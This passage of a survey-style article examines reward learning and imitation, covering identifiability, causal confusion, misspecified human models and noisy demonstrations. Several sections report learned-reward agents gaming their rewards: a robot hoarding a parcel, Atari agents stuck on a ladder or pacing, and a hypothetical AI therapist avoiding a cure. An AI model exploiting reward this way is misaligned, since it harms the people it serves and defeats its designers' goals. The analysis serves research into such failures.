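Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any change in dynamics, even a slight one in a single state, and for any change in the discount, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. The rewards that fit the demonstrations then always include two that are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows, so they in effect rank policies in opposite orders.

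| Change to the reward | Hidden if the teacher is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy? | Hidden if the teacher is optimal? | Can it mislead under new dynamics? | Under a new discount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moving reward between chance outcomes, same average | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | Not if the teacher's degree of randomness is known | Yes | No | No |
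| Other changes that keep the same actions best, such as a flower-bed penalty of 3 instead of 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This ambiguity weakens one of the main arguments for learning a reward, that it transfers better than a policy. Cao and colleagues support that argument with a point the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976: people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a rule fitted to old behaviour predicts poorly under new conditions. The argument holds for the true reward, but a learner doesn't have the true reward, only one of the many that fit the data.

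One of those rewards transfers no better than a cloned policy. Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward λ ln π(a | s), which is the policy written as a reward. In the depot example, with λ = 1, this reward is −0.26 for heading to the depot, −1.46 for going direct and 0 for the last leg. The depot trip is 1.2 better at any discount, so when deliveries become urgent, a planner that keeps the bonus for randomising still stops there on 77% of trips, while the shopkeeper would stop on only 12%. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator of this kind.

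These theorems describe the worst case, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. If the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm favours simple rewards, the learned reward will probably be close to the true one, provided that the simple rewards which fit the same behaviour are also close to each other. Few people would guess that a shopkeeper's reward is −18 for going to a depot and 28 for leaving it, but it is less obvious that rewards of 4, 7 and −2 are less plausible than 6, 0 and 8. Learned rewards may well transfer in practice, but when they do, it is largely because of the designer's assumptions about which rewards are plausible. The robot that inferred the flower-bed penalty could use it on a new street because it already had the rest of the reward.

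### Demonstrations from several environments

Cao and colleagues also offer the best reply to this pessimism, which is to observe someone pursuing the same goal in more than one environment. In the depot example, the unknown rewards are a (shop to depot), b (depot to house) and c (shop to house). On ordinary days the shopkeeper stops at the depot on 77% of trips, which gives the equation a + 0.9b − c = 1.2. Both columns of the earlier table satisfy it. If the robot also sees her on urgent days, when her discount factor is 0.5 and she stops there on 12% of trips, it gets a second equation, a + 0.5b − c = −2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4b = 3.2, so b = 8 and a − c = −6. This rules out the shaped reward, which has b = −2. The rewards are now known except for a constant that could be added to both a and c, which can't affect any choice.

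Their second theorem shows that two environments are enough in general. If two demonstrators share a reward and maximise causal entropy, and their discounts or dynamics differ sufficiently, their policies determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sharpens this result by giving necessary and sufficient conditions for two experts and for three. Amin and Singh had earlier shown that demonstrations in suitably chosen environments can determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant. A single environment can sometimes suffice too, if the task has a deadline and the reward doesn't change over time. Behaviour changes as the deadline approaches because fewer future rewards remain, so early and late decisions can provide the information that would otherwise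 require a second environment.

In practice the two environments need to be quite different. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies can otherwise grow when the learner solves the equations. Suppose the robot's estimate of how often the shopkeeper visits the depot on urgent days is off by two percentage points. If her discount factor on those days is 0.5, the estimate of b falls between about 7.6 and 8.5. If the discount factor is 0.85, the range widens to between 6.1 and 9.8.

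A more basic limit is that Cao and colleagues attach reward to a state and an action, whereas people often care about outcomes. Crossing a lawn might ruin the grass on a wet day but not on a dry one. The average reward for crossing then differs between the two days, so it is wrong to assume that both sets of demonstrations share one reward.

Comparisons can also settle some questions that demonstrations leave open, such as differences between rewards in states the expert never visited, though Gleave and Toyer note that comparisons take more mental effort from the person answering. A person who compares what happens after a slip with what happens without one judges the outcomes directly, which would distinguish reward A from reward B. Comparisons between complete trips from the same start would still not reveal potential shaping, because it changes the total reward of every such trip by the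 same amount.

### Policies that fit for the wrong reason

This ambiguity doesn't directly affect behavioural cloning, but cloning has a similar problem because several policies can fit the same demonstrations. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two networks that learn to drive from recordings of the same driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well. On the road, the network with less information drives well, but the other doesn't because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

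The wrong rule can match recorded driving very accurately. Suppose the light lags one frame behind the brake, and a recording of 1,000 frames contains five stretches of braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it makes ten errors and is 99% accurate. A network that brakes when it detects pedestrians might easily do worse. But a car controlled by the light rule would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

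*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake in probabilities. When the light is on, the probability that the driver is braking is close to 1. If somebody switched the light on by hand, her probability of braking would be no higher than usual. The clone learns the first probability, but safe driving depends on the second.

De Haan and colleagues tested for this confusion in two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on two versions of the same synthetic demonstrations. The "confounded" version added the previous action to the network's input, as an extra number or a symbol drawn on the screen. The "original" version replaced the number with noise or left the screen unchanged. All the networks had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. Networks trained on the original version approached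 the expert's score as the data grew, while those trained on the confounded version needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the confounded network played worse than the original one although it predicted the held-back actions better.

They found the same pattern in driving results that Wang and colleagues had published from a realistic video game. Giving the clone a history of the car's positions improved its perplexity on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better). But when it drove, it covered only 54% of the distance that the clone without history managed, with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision figures vary widely, and Wang and colleagues did not attribute their result to causal confusion, so it is consistent with that diagnosis but does not prove it.

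Held-back demonstrations can't expose the problem because the expert was driving in those as well. De Haan and colleagues therefore look for evidence elsewhere:

1. Train one network on inputs with random subsets of the variables hidden, so that it contains a policy for every guess about which variables matter.
2. Run these policies and find the states where they disagree most.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those states, or, if no expert is available, score each policy by the return it earns.
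4. Keep the guess that does best.

This reportedly needs far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of asking the expert to label states the learner reaches. The version without an expert requires the return, information about the goal that plain imitation never uses.

Spencer and colleagues' objection, that enough varied data would have fixed these clones, is fair when the light and the road sometimes don't match in the recordings, as in 1% of the frames above. If they always matched, more recordings of the same kind would not help. Newer work still treats the problem as open. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls it the latching problem and models it with a hidden cause, the hazard that made the expert brake. *GABRIL* (2025) adds data on where the expert was looking. If a driver is looking at a pedestrian when she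 brakes, that is some evidence that she isn't braking because of the dashboard light.

### Rewards that latch onto the wrong feature

Learned rewards can make the same mistake. Suppose the shopkeeper compares films of the two routes and always prefers the pavement, which happens to pass a lamp post. A reward of −5 for treading on flowers predicts her answers exactly as well as a reward of +5 for passing the lamp post. Five hundred more comparisons of the same routes wouldn't separate them. If the council moves the lamp post to the far side of the flower bed, the second reward sends the robot across the flowers. (A strong optimiser might also find that it can walk past the lamp post again and again.)

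Tien and colleagues studied this kind of confusion in reward learning from pairwise preferences. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), they found it in three robot tasks, even with large numbers of preferences. They varied the type of training data, the capacity of the reward model and the way they generated the preferences. Demonstrations designed to teach made learning more efficient, but every method of collecting preferences was prone to the confusion. This would be expected if the confusion comes from features that vary together in the data.

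### What each learner has to settle

Ambiguity about the goal and ambiguity about the cue matter at different times. A cloned policy must respond to the right cue as soon as it takes control, because its own actions then determine whether the brake light comes on. It doesn't need the goal as long as the task stays the same.

On ordinary days, a clone that stops at the depot on 77% of trips matches the shopkeeper's behavior whether she wants both parcels delivered or just likes the depot. A reward learner that has to plan for urgent days must distinguish these goals, but it can't do so from recordings of ordinary days.

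## When the model of the human is wrong

The robot could infer the shopkeeper's flower-bed penalty from her lapses only because it had the right model of how she errs. Nobody has such a model of a real person. Skalse and Abate remark that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. But a reward learner needs some model, so it uses one that is partly false, and the model's errors end up in the learned reward.

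### Alice and the deadline

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can either work and lose 1 point, or wait and lose nothing. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The learner has to infer R from what she does. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

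A perfectly rational Alice would work on day 1 or never, since waiting doesn't make the work any easier. A learner that assumes near-optimal choice therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that R is below 1. After six days it has wrongly become very confident that Alice doesn't care about the task. When she works on the last day, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because it now explains the whole sequence as random noise.

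A second learner allows for the possibility that Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives far more weight to today than to tomorrow. A common formula divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + kt. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.5, and the reward arrives the day after she works:

- work today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25
- work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33

Alice decides to work tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same calculation and puts the work off again. On the ninth day she can't postpone it any longer, so she works, because a value of 0.25 is better than nothing. This Alice values the paper at two and a half times the effort of writing it, yet her behavior matches the record exactly. Steinhardt and Evans report that the learner that allows for discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper.

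### Actions, information and plans

Procrastination is one of many things a learner can misunderstand. Steinhardt and Evans group them under the person's actions, information and long-term plans.

If the learner wrongly assumes that a person could have done something, it may infer that she strongly values not doing it. With video, there is also the problem of deciding what counts as an action. If somebody attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is evidence about his values. An off-the-shelf action classifier will label the blow as an action or not, and the reward learner can't check that label because it never observes what went on in the pilot's head.

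A learner has to account for what people know, because people act on what they believe. A learner that assumes full knowledge sees someone walk to a café that has already closed and infers that they enjoy walking. A learner may also infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password likes resetting it.

Long-term plans are hard to infer because a wrong explanation can predict almost as well as the right one. Suppose a person does something boring for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions correctly. One that models her goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors in its model of her plan would bring it below 99%, and a method that selects for accuracy would then prefer the wrong explanation. Most available data makes this worse because websites record short snapshots of many people. A log might include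 a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam.

Steinhardt and Evans are not reassured by the argument that the right explanation of a person's behavior should predict the details best. They call the argument reasonable, since someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who reads for pleasure. But linguists also expected language models built on grammatical trees to predict text better than models that treat it as a plain sequence of words, and they were wrong.

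### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, describes an "easy goal inference problem" that sets aside all the practical obstacles. Given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thinks this problem is wide open.

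Predicting a person's behaviour more accurately can't fix a wrong model of her mistakes. A lookup table of what she does in every situation would predict her perfectly, but a machine that followed it would only imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine needs an error model that separates her mistakes from the behaviour that serves her aims. Two error models can separate them differently and still predict the same behaviour, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to choose between them.

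Suppose the table shows that the shopkeeper crosses the flowers whenever a customer has phoned to complain. This could be a lapse under pressure, or a sensible decision that an angry customer matters more than the flowers. The table also contains what she would say if asked, but that doesn't settle which it is. Mindermann and Armstrong cite experiments in which people changed their judgement of what was rational after hearing an argument, or described their values differently when the questions came in a different order.

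Christiano also doubts that the question of what a person is optimising always has an answer. For the human brain, the most principled answer is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants a machine to pursue for them.

### Why simplicity does not help

Mindermann and Armstrong formalise part of this worry as a theorem. A person's planner p maps her reward R to her observed policy π, so p(R) = π. Any policy is compatible with any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. An earlier result by Everitt and colleagues then implies that, whatever policy a machine adopts, some reward compatible with the evidence gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

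The natural reply is that such planners are contrived, and that a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) should exclude them. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. They then show that several absurd explanations are among the simplest available. Take a shopkeeper who always uses the pavement:

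| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and acts from pure habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates every move she makes and always picks the worst |
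| Her real planner, applied to the negative of the reward | The negative of her real reward | She wants late parcels and trampled flowers, and pursues them exactly backwards |

The last row works because the two minus signs cancel. If the planner −p maps any reward to the policy that p would produce for the negative of that reward, then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π.

A preference for simplicity doesn't exclude these pairs. A program that outputs her true planner and reward needs one more line to apply the planner to the reward and get π, and a few more to turn π into any of the first three pairs. So none of the three can be much longer than the true pair, and the same argument works from any other pair that fits, including the shortest. To output the fourth pair, the program only has to add the minus signs.

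Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the true pair is considerably longer. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why this seems to happen more with chocolate than with wine. This is only a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair. Even if it is false, simplicity can't separate the true pair from its negative.

The argument depends on the programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the true pair is a single character, but they would need to know the true pair to do so. The result holds in any language where the basic steps are short to write.

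Demonstrations in several environments don't solve this problem, although they help a lot when the behavioural model is right. A person who wanted the opposite of what the shopkeeper wants, and who always chose the actions that least served those wants, would behave just as she does in every environment.

### Three replies

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and propose building them into the learner. Assuming that people rarely do the exact opposite of what they want would rule out the last two rows of the table, though all four rows are easy to reject. It is harder to choose between two sensible readings of the shopkeeper's hurry, and it is unclear which widely shared assumption would decide it.

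Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict the task. Christiano accepts that inferring goals works well enough in narrow domains, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is nearly right. He gives driving from one point to another as an example, and doubts that the same approach could design a city or run a company. This probably explains how IRL can have a good practical record despite its bleak theory.

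The most ambitious reply is to learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah's team used demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that general biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge. Skalse and Abate likewise report that the approach ran into significant practical challenges. Mindermann and Armstrong are more positive about one attempt of this kind, which starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. But that starting point is also a normative assumption, since it favours roughly sensible planners over roughly perverse ones.

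Results are better when the designer knows which bias to expect. Hong and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a learner given the type of irrationality could infer the reward better from an irrational human than from an optimal expert.

### How much error is tolerable?

No behavioural model will be perfect, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward.

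Some errors are harmless. If the robot has to learn every reward on the map and assumes β = 1 for a shopkeeper whose β is 0.462, it will infer rewards that are 0.462 times the true ones, apart from differences that can't be detected from behaviour, and the ranking of policies won't change. The same error sent the robot through the flowers in the roadworks example because it already knew the step cost and the delivery bonus on their true scale, so only the flower-bed penalty shrank.

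Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions that determine how far a person can depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong. They find that the standard models tolerate some departures but are highly sensitive to others. Even a mild error about the person's discount factor or how the environment works can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

In the depot example, suppose this time that the rewards of −18 for the leg to the depot and 28 for the leg from it are the shopkeeper's true ones. Suppose also that a discount factor of 0.9 reflects what she really cares about, so the depot trip is worth 7.2 and the direct trip 6. But she is slightly too impatient in the moment and chooses as if the factor were 0.85, which makes the depot trip worth 5.8. With β = 1, she stops at the depot on 45% of trips. A robot that assumes she chooses with a factor of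 0.9 infers that the depot trip must be worth slightly less than the direct one, so it never stops there. It earns 6 per trip, while a clone that copies her 45% earns 6.54 on average.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion using a different analysis. They measure error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, which is how much the model underestimates, on average, the log probability of the person's actions. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred parameters θ̃.

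They first show that in any task with continuous actions, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet for whom the inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared distance. Their construction is rather artificial. The person follows the model almost everywhere but, if her reward has a certain value, is vastly more likely to take exactly the actions in the demonstrations. The demonstrations are then overwhelming evidence for that reward, but a learner with the slightly wrong model misses it.

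The good news requires an assumption that rules out such people. Roughly, if raising some reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. (Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better.) Hong and colleagues call this strong log-concavity and express its strength as a constant c. Then, on average over datasets:

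E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × the average KL divergence in the states the person visits

So the reward error shrinks as the human model improves. For a wrong discount factor, they bound the divergence by 2|A|R_max|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)), where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and real discount factors. But this bound can be large even when the assumed factor is close to the real one. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.85, it is about 27. A divergence that large would mean the model typically gives the person's actions probabilities hundreds of billions of times too low.

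One paper finds that a wrong discount factor can be ruinous, while Hong and colleagues bound the damage. The results differ largely because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which excludes potential shaping. Without that assumption, the true reward may contain potentials of any size, and large potentials magnify a small error in the discount factor, as in the depot example.

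Skalse and Abate also object to squared distance as a measure of reward error. The depot figures from the previous section illustrate the problem. The rewards 6, 0 and 8 and their shaped version 4, 7 and −2 are 153 apart in squared distance, yet they rank every policy identically at a discount factor of 0.9. Lowering the 8 to 6.6 changes the reward by a squared distance of less than 2 but reverses the choice of route. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their measure. They also acknowledge that an unlucky new environment can magnify any small disagreement between rewards.

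### Demonstrators who are still learning

Hong and colleagues found no sign of the catastrophic case in their experiments. They simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control, in small grid worlds where the robot slipped 30% of the time. In each case, a more accurate model of the human led to a more accurate inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also simulated people who were still learning the task. None of the standard models fits such people, because a novice's errors follow a pattern that changes with practice. The task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the algorithm had to infer the pad's position from the player's flying. A beginner who keeps landing short looks like an expert aiming for a nearer pad. The researchers varied the simulated player's skill by stopping its training earlier or later. The error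 in the inferred position grew gradually with the player's inexperience.

For a test with real people, the researchers recorded ten players, trained a clone on the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this human policy into the assumed near-optimal model, the inferred position steadily improved.

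These results are encouraging, but in every experiment the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the pad, which left the learner few ways to go badly wrong. A human's improvement with practice can also mislead a learner without causing a dramatic failure. Suppose the shopkeeper visits the depot on half her trips when she is new to the job and on 77% once she is experienced. A robot that pools equal numbers of early and late trips sees a rate of 63.5% and estimates the depot's advantage at 0.55 points instead of 1.2. It still picks the right route, but it would wrongly abandon the depot if a toll of 0.6 points were added there.

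### Means mistaken for ends

Comparisons also rely on a behavioural model. The standard Bradley-Terry set-up assumes that people compare clips by the sum of the rewards in each. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, which found that differences in regret predict people's answers better. For example, a clip of the robot walking towards the customer's door and a clip of it walking away both earn −1 per step. The standard model therefore predicts that people will be indifferent between them, but anyone watching would prefer the clip of the robot walking towards the door.

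If a person prefers the clip of a robot approaching a door, she is judging where the robot will end up. A learner that treats her preference as a judgment of immediate reward will assign reward to approaching doors in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this mismatch can do.

Their example has three states, which the delivery robot can illustrate. In the common state, the robot waits for an order, which arrives each minute with a small probability ε, say 1/50. When an order arrives, the robot picks up the parcel and loses 1 point for each minute it carries it. If it moves on, it delivers the parcel, earns M = 20 points and returns to waiting. If it chooses to stay, it keeps holding the parcel.

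Now suppose that the learned reward is correct except that it gives M/20, or 1 point, for each minute of carrying a parcel.

| Policy | Share of time waiting, carrying, delivering | True reward per minute | Learned reward per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver every order | 50/52, 1/52, 1/52 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Pick up a parcel and hold it for ever | 0, 1, 0 (in the long run) | −1 | 1 |
| Ignore all orders | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

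The robot that maximises the learned reward picks up the first parcel and never delivers it. Its average true reward is −1, the lowest any policy can achieve. Delivering gives a far higher reward than carrying under either reward function, but the robot has a long wait after each delivery, whereas it can collect the point for carrying every minute.

Marklund and colleagues write the learned reward as a mixture, (1 − κ)r + κV, where κ is the degree of confusion (they use a different letter), r is the true reward, and V is the value of a state, meaning the future reward it leads to beyond the average. If the value of waiting is set to zero, carrying has a value of 18.27 and delivering 19.63. Carrying is valuable because a delivery is only one step away. With κ = 0.05 the robot still delivers its parcels, but from about κ = 0.072 it holds on to them. They prove in their first theorem that the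 same collapse happens with any degree of confusion, however small, when M is large enough and ε small enough.

They then derive the confusion from the standard method of learning from comparisons. Suppose the person compares single moves from the same starting state, and judges each by the reward so far plus the value of the state it reaches. The starting state is the same for both moves, so its reward cancels, and the chance that she prefers one move depends only on the difference in V between the two destinations. The learner assumes it depends on the difference in r. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward is therefore V plus a constant, which corresponds to κ = 1. In the parcel example, it gives 18.27 points per minute for holding a parcel, which ruins the policy whenever a delivery is worth more than about 1.02. Longer clips contain more real reward, which makes the mixture less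 extreme but does not eliminate it.

Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it is harmless here because the robot loses the bonus when it leaves a promising state and earns nothing extra by staying there. With a reward for being in the state, the robot keeps what it has earned after it leaves.

How often this happens in practice is less certain. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues that trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to get past a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent paced beneath a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Both examples fit the theory, though Marklund and colleagues suspect the Private Eye reward had another fault too. Their theorems cover only the three-state task, and they expect their definition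 of confusion to be too strict for real systems. They suggest the danger is greatest when a rewarding state is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding one is easy to stay in.

Watching the robot and fixing the reward when it starts hoarding parcels may not be enough, as Marklund and colleagues argue with the example of an AI therapist. The therapist learns from transcripts to reward short periods in which a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder resists a compulsion. A cured patient provides no more of these periods, so the therapist may score highest by never building up to a cure. The provider could correct that reward, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

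### False beliefs about the world

A rater's judgement also depends on what she thinks would happen next, and she may be wrong. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 211 people to test whether such beliefs change feedback when the goal stays the same.

The participants helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who has to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers randomly assigned each person a picture of dry grass or ice. They also gave each person, again at random, a text saying either that the ground was stable and the edges safe, or that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The participants never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't learn by watching whether the ground was actually slippery.

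Each participant rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes, then gave feedback in three games: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to stop and replan. The researchers scored how close the feedback came to the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

The "safe" text lowered danger ratings by 1.33 standard deviations among people who saw grass and by 0.92 among those who saw ice. People who thought the edges more dangerous favoured more cautious routes. The text's effect on feedback through these beliefs averaged 0.46 standard deviations across the two pictures (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65). Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, which suggests that switching from comparisons to corrections would not remove the problem.

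The text also had a direct effect that the ratings did not capture, of 0.48 standard deviations with grass and 0.66 with ice. Some of this effect may come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, although the texts only described the ground. The researchers randomised the texts but not the beliefs, so the estimate of the effect through beliefs is weaker evidence than the estimate of the overall effect. Nearly all the participants were affiliated with one American university, and the contrast between the texts was much starker than most real misunderstandings.

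Shaheen and colleagues trained no reward model on this feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure how wrong the learned reward would be, but we can easily estimate the size of a possible error from the numbers in their game. Elfie loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and on slippery ground slips from a tile beside a hole one time in three. A rater who believes the ground is slippery therefore expects a loss of about 33 points, on average, from stepping on such a tile. A learner that knows the ground is firm, and assumes the rater knows it too, has to explain her caution by something other than risk. The simplest explanation is a penalty of about 33 points for the tile itself, and a robot with that reward would walk thirty extra steps to avoid one harmless tile.

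Some algorithms estimate a person's beliefs along with their reward. Shaheen and colleagues cite Gong and Zhang (2020), who did this and showed that ignoring false beliefs can lead a learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Letting raters watch the robot might also help, but a nervous rater may stop it whenever it nears an edge and never learn that the edge was safe.

### What the imitator avoids and what it copies

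A behavioural clone avoids most of these errors because it doesn't need a model of why people act as they do. If it is trained on someone who delivers every parcel, it delivers parcels and earns 0.37 per minute. A clone of someone who fears the edge walks around the edge on maps like hers, but it doesn't learn a 33-point penalty that could distort its plans elsewhere. Steinhardt and Evans note, however, that a system that learns a policy from video also has to recognise what the people in it are doing, so misreading an action harms it too.

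But the clone also copies the mistakes. A clone of Alice would leave every paper until the ninth day, however much she wished she could start earlier. The clone that Hong and colleagues trained on their ten players copied their poor sense of gravity.

In familiar states, the clone does about as badly as its teacher. A reward learner with a wrong behavioural model might do better than the teacher, or it might make a mistake no shopkeeper would make, such as holding one parcel for ever. When its optimised policy differs from what she does on streets she knows well, the difference could be an improvement or a result of the wrong model, and by Christiano's argument her behaviour alone can't show which. Somebody has to ask her about that specific difference before the robot acts on it.

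## When demonstrations and ratings are noisy or poor

Even a learner with a perfect model of human choice would struggle if its teachers were careless, unskilled or at odds with each other. These problems need different remedies. Careless teachers sometimes depart at random from what they usually do. Unskilled teachers err consistently, because they usually do the worse thing or never find the better one. Teachers who are at odds may all be competent, but they differ in skill or goals.

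### What a clone does with each defect

Slips do the least harm. When the shopkeeper crossed the flower bed on two trips in ten, a clone that matched her probabilities earned 5.4 per trip, while one that always took her most common action earned 6. Copying the most common action is less reliable when there are few recorded trips, though. If she slips on 20% of trips, the slips outnumber the good choices in about 10% of three-trip recordings but under 1% of ten-trip recordings.

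If the shopkeeper lacks skill, copying her most common action can make matters worse. Suppose she thinks the flower bed is a good route and crosses it on six trips in ten. A clone that matches how often she takes each route now earns 4.2 on average, while one that always takes her most common route earns 3. Neither clone can discover a route she never takes. If an alley behind the shop reaches the house in three steps without touching the flowers, it is worth 7, but she can't demonstrate it if she has never heard of it. Her clone can then earn at most 6, however many trips she records.

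A mixture of demonstrations can produce behaviour that no teacher would choose. If half the demonstrators pass a tree one metre to the left of its centre and half pass one metre to the right, a clone that outputs a single position and minimises squared error will go straight into the tree. Its average loss there is 1, compared with (0 + 4)/2 = 2 on either of the demonstrators' paths. More recordings won't change this. A clone that predicts a probability for each side avoids the tree, but it can still do badly when the teachers differ in skill. If three couriers in ten always cross the flowers and the other seven never do, the clone earns 5.1, less than most of its teachers.

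### Filtering the demonstrations

The obvious remedy is to drop the bad demonstrations or give them less weight in training, but the hard part is deciding which ones are bad. Without the three careless couriers, the clone earns 6. Robotics needs this remedy because people usually record demonstrations by steering the robot remotely, and *Quality over Quantity* (2026) lists operator error and uneven skill among the reasons such data are noisy.

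Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, judge each demonstration by its effect on the robot's results:

1. Train a clone on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it a number of times, scoring each run +1 for success and −1 for failure.
3. For every action the robot took, estimate how much a little extra training weight on a given demonstration would have raised the probability of that action. This estimate, called an influence function, uses the gradients of the trained network, so nobody has to retrain it for each demonstration.
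4. Add up these effects for each demonstration, counting them as positive in successful runs and negative in failed ones.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

They tested the method on a robot arm. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding the bin, and the rest showed picking it up and placing it. They then secretly shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original clone always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation by influence, the robot succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the background colour in the demonstrations was correlated with the right way to pull. Curation raised success from 44% to 84%. Each figure comes from 25 runs, so the gain in the second task, from 11 successes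 to 21, is large but imprecisely measured.

Human judgements of quality were an unreliable guide. On simulated tasks with quality labels, a rival method kept better-rated demonstrations, but policies cloned from the influence-based selection did as well or better. On the bin task, scoring demonstrations by quality hurt performance because picking up the bin looks more erratic than sliding it. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) similarly reports that scores based only on the recorded actions, such as smoothness, miss the structural defects that degrade a cloned policy.

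How many demonstrations to remove also depends on the task. In a simulated lifting task, Agia and colleagues needed only about 15% of the demonstrations to get the best performance. In another task, called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. They hypothesize that filtering helps most when a task demands precision, and that tasks with more room for error may even benefit from some low-quality demonstrations.

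Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, train a classifier to distinguish the robot's successful runs from its failures, then use it to filter the demonstrations. They report success rates 15 to 35 percentage points higher than when training on all the data. Their method needs at least one success, so Agia and colleagues could not apply it to the bin task. *SCIZOR* (2025) removes near-duplicates and cuts out stretches of a demonstration in which the task makes little progress, so it keeps the good parts of a clumsy recording. *Quality over Quantity* also uses influence functions, and reports gains of up to 30% in success on real robots over filters that compare states and actions.

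Several of these methods require information about whether the robot succeeded, which makes them a little like reward learning. The imitator still can't find the alley, because filtering only selects from what the teachers did.

### Random and systematic errors in ratings

Suppose the shopkeeper compares films of the two routes but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. These errors reduce the share of comparisons favouring the pavement from 95.3% to 86.2%. Most still favour the pavement, but the learner needs more comparisons to establish her preference. If e is the error rate, the number needed to distinguish a slight preference from random choice grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 for an error rate of 10% and just over 6 for 30%.

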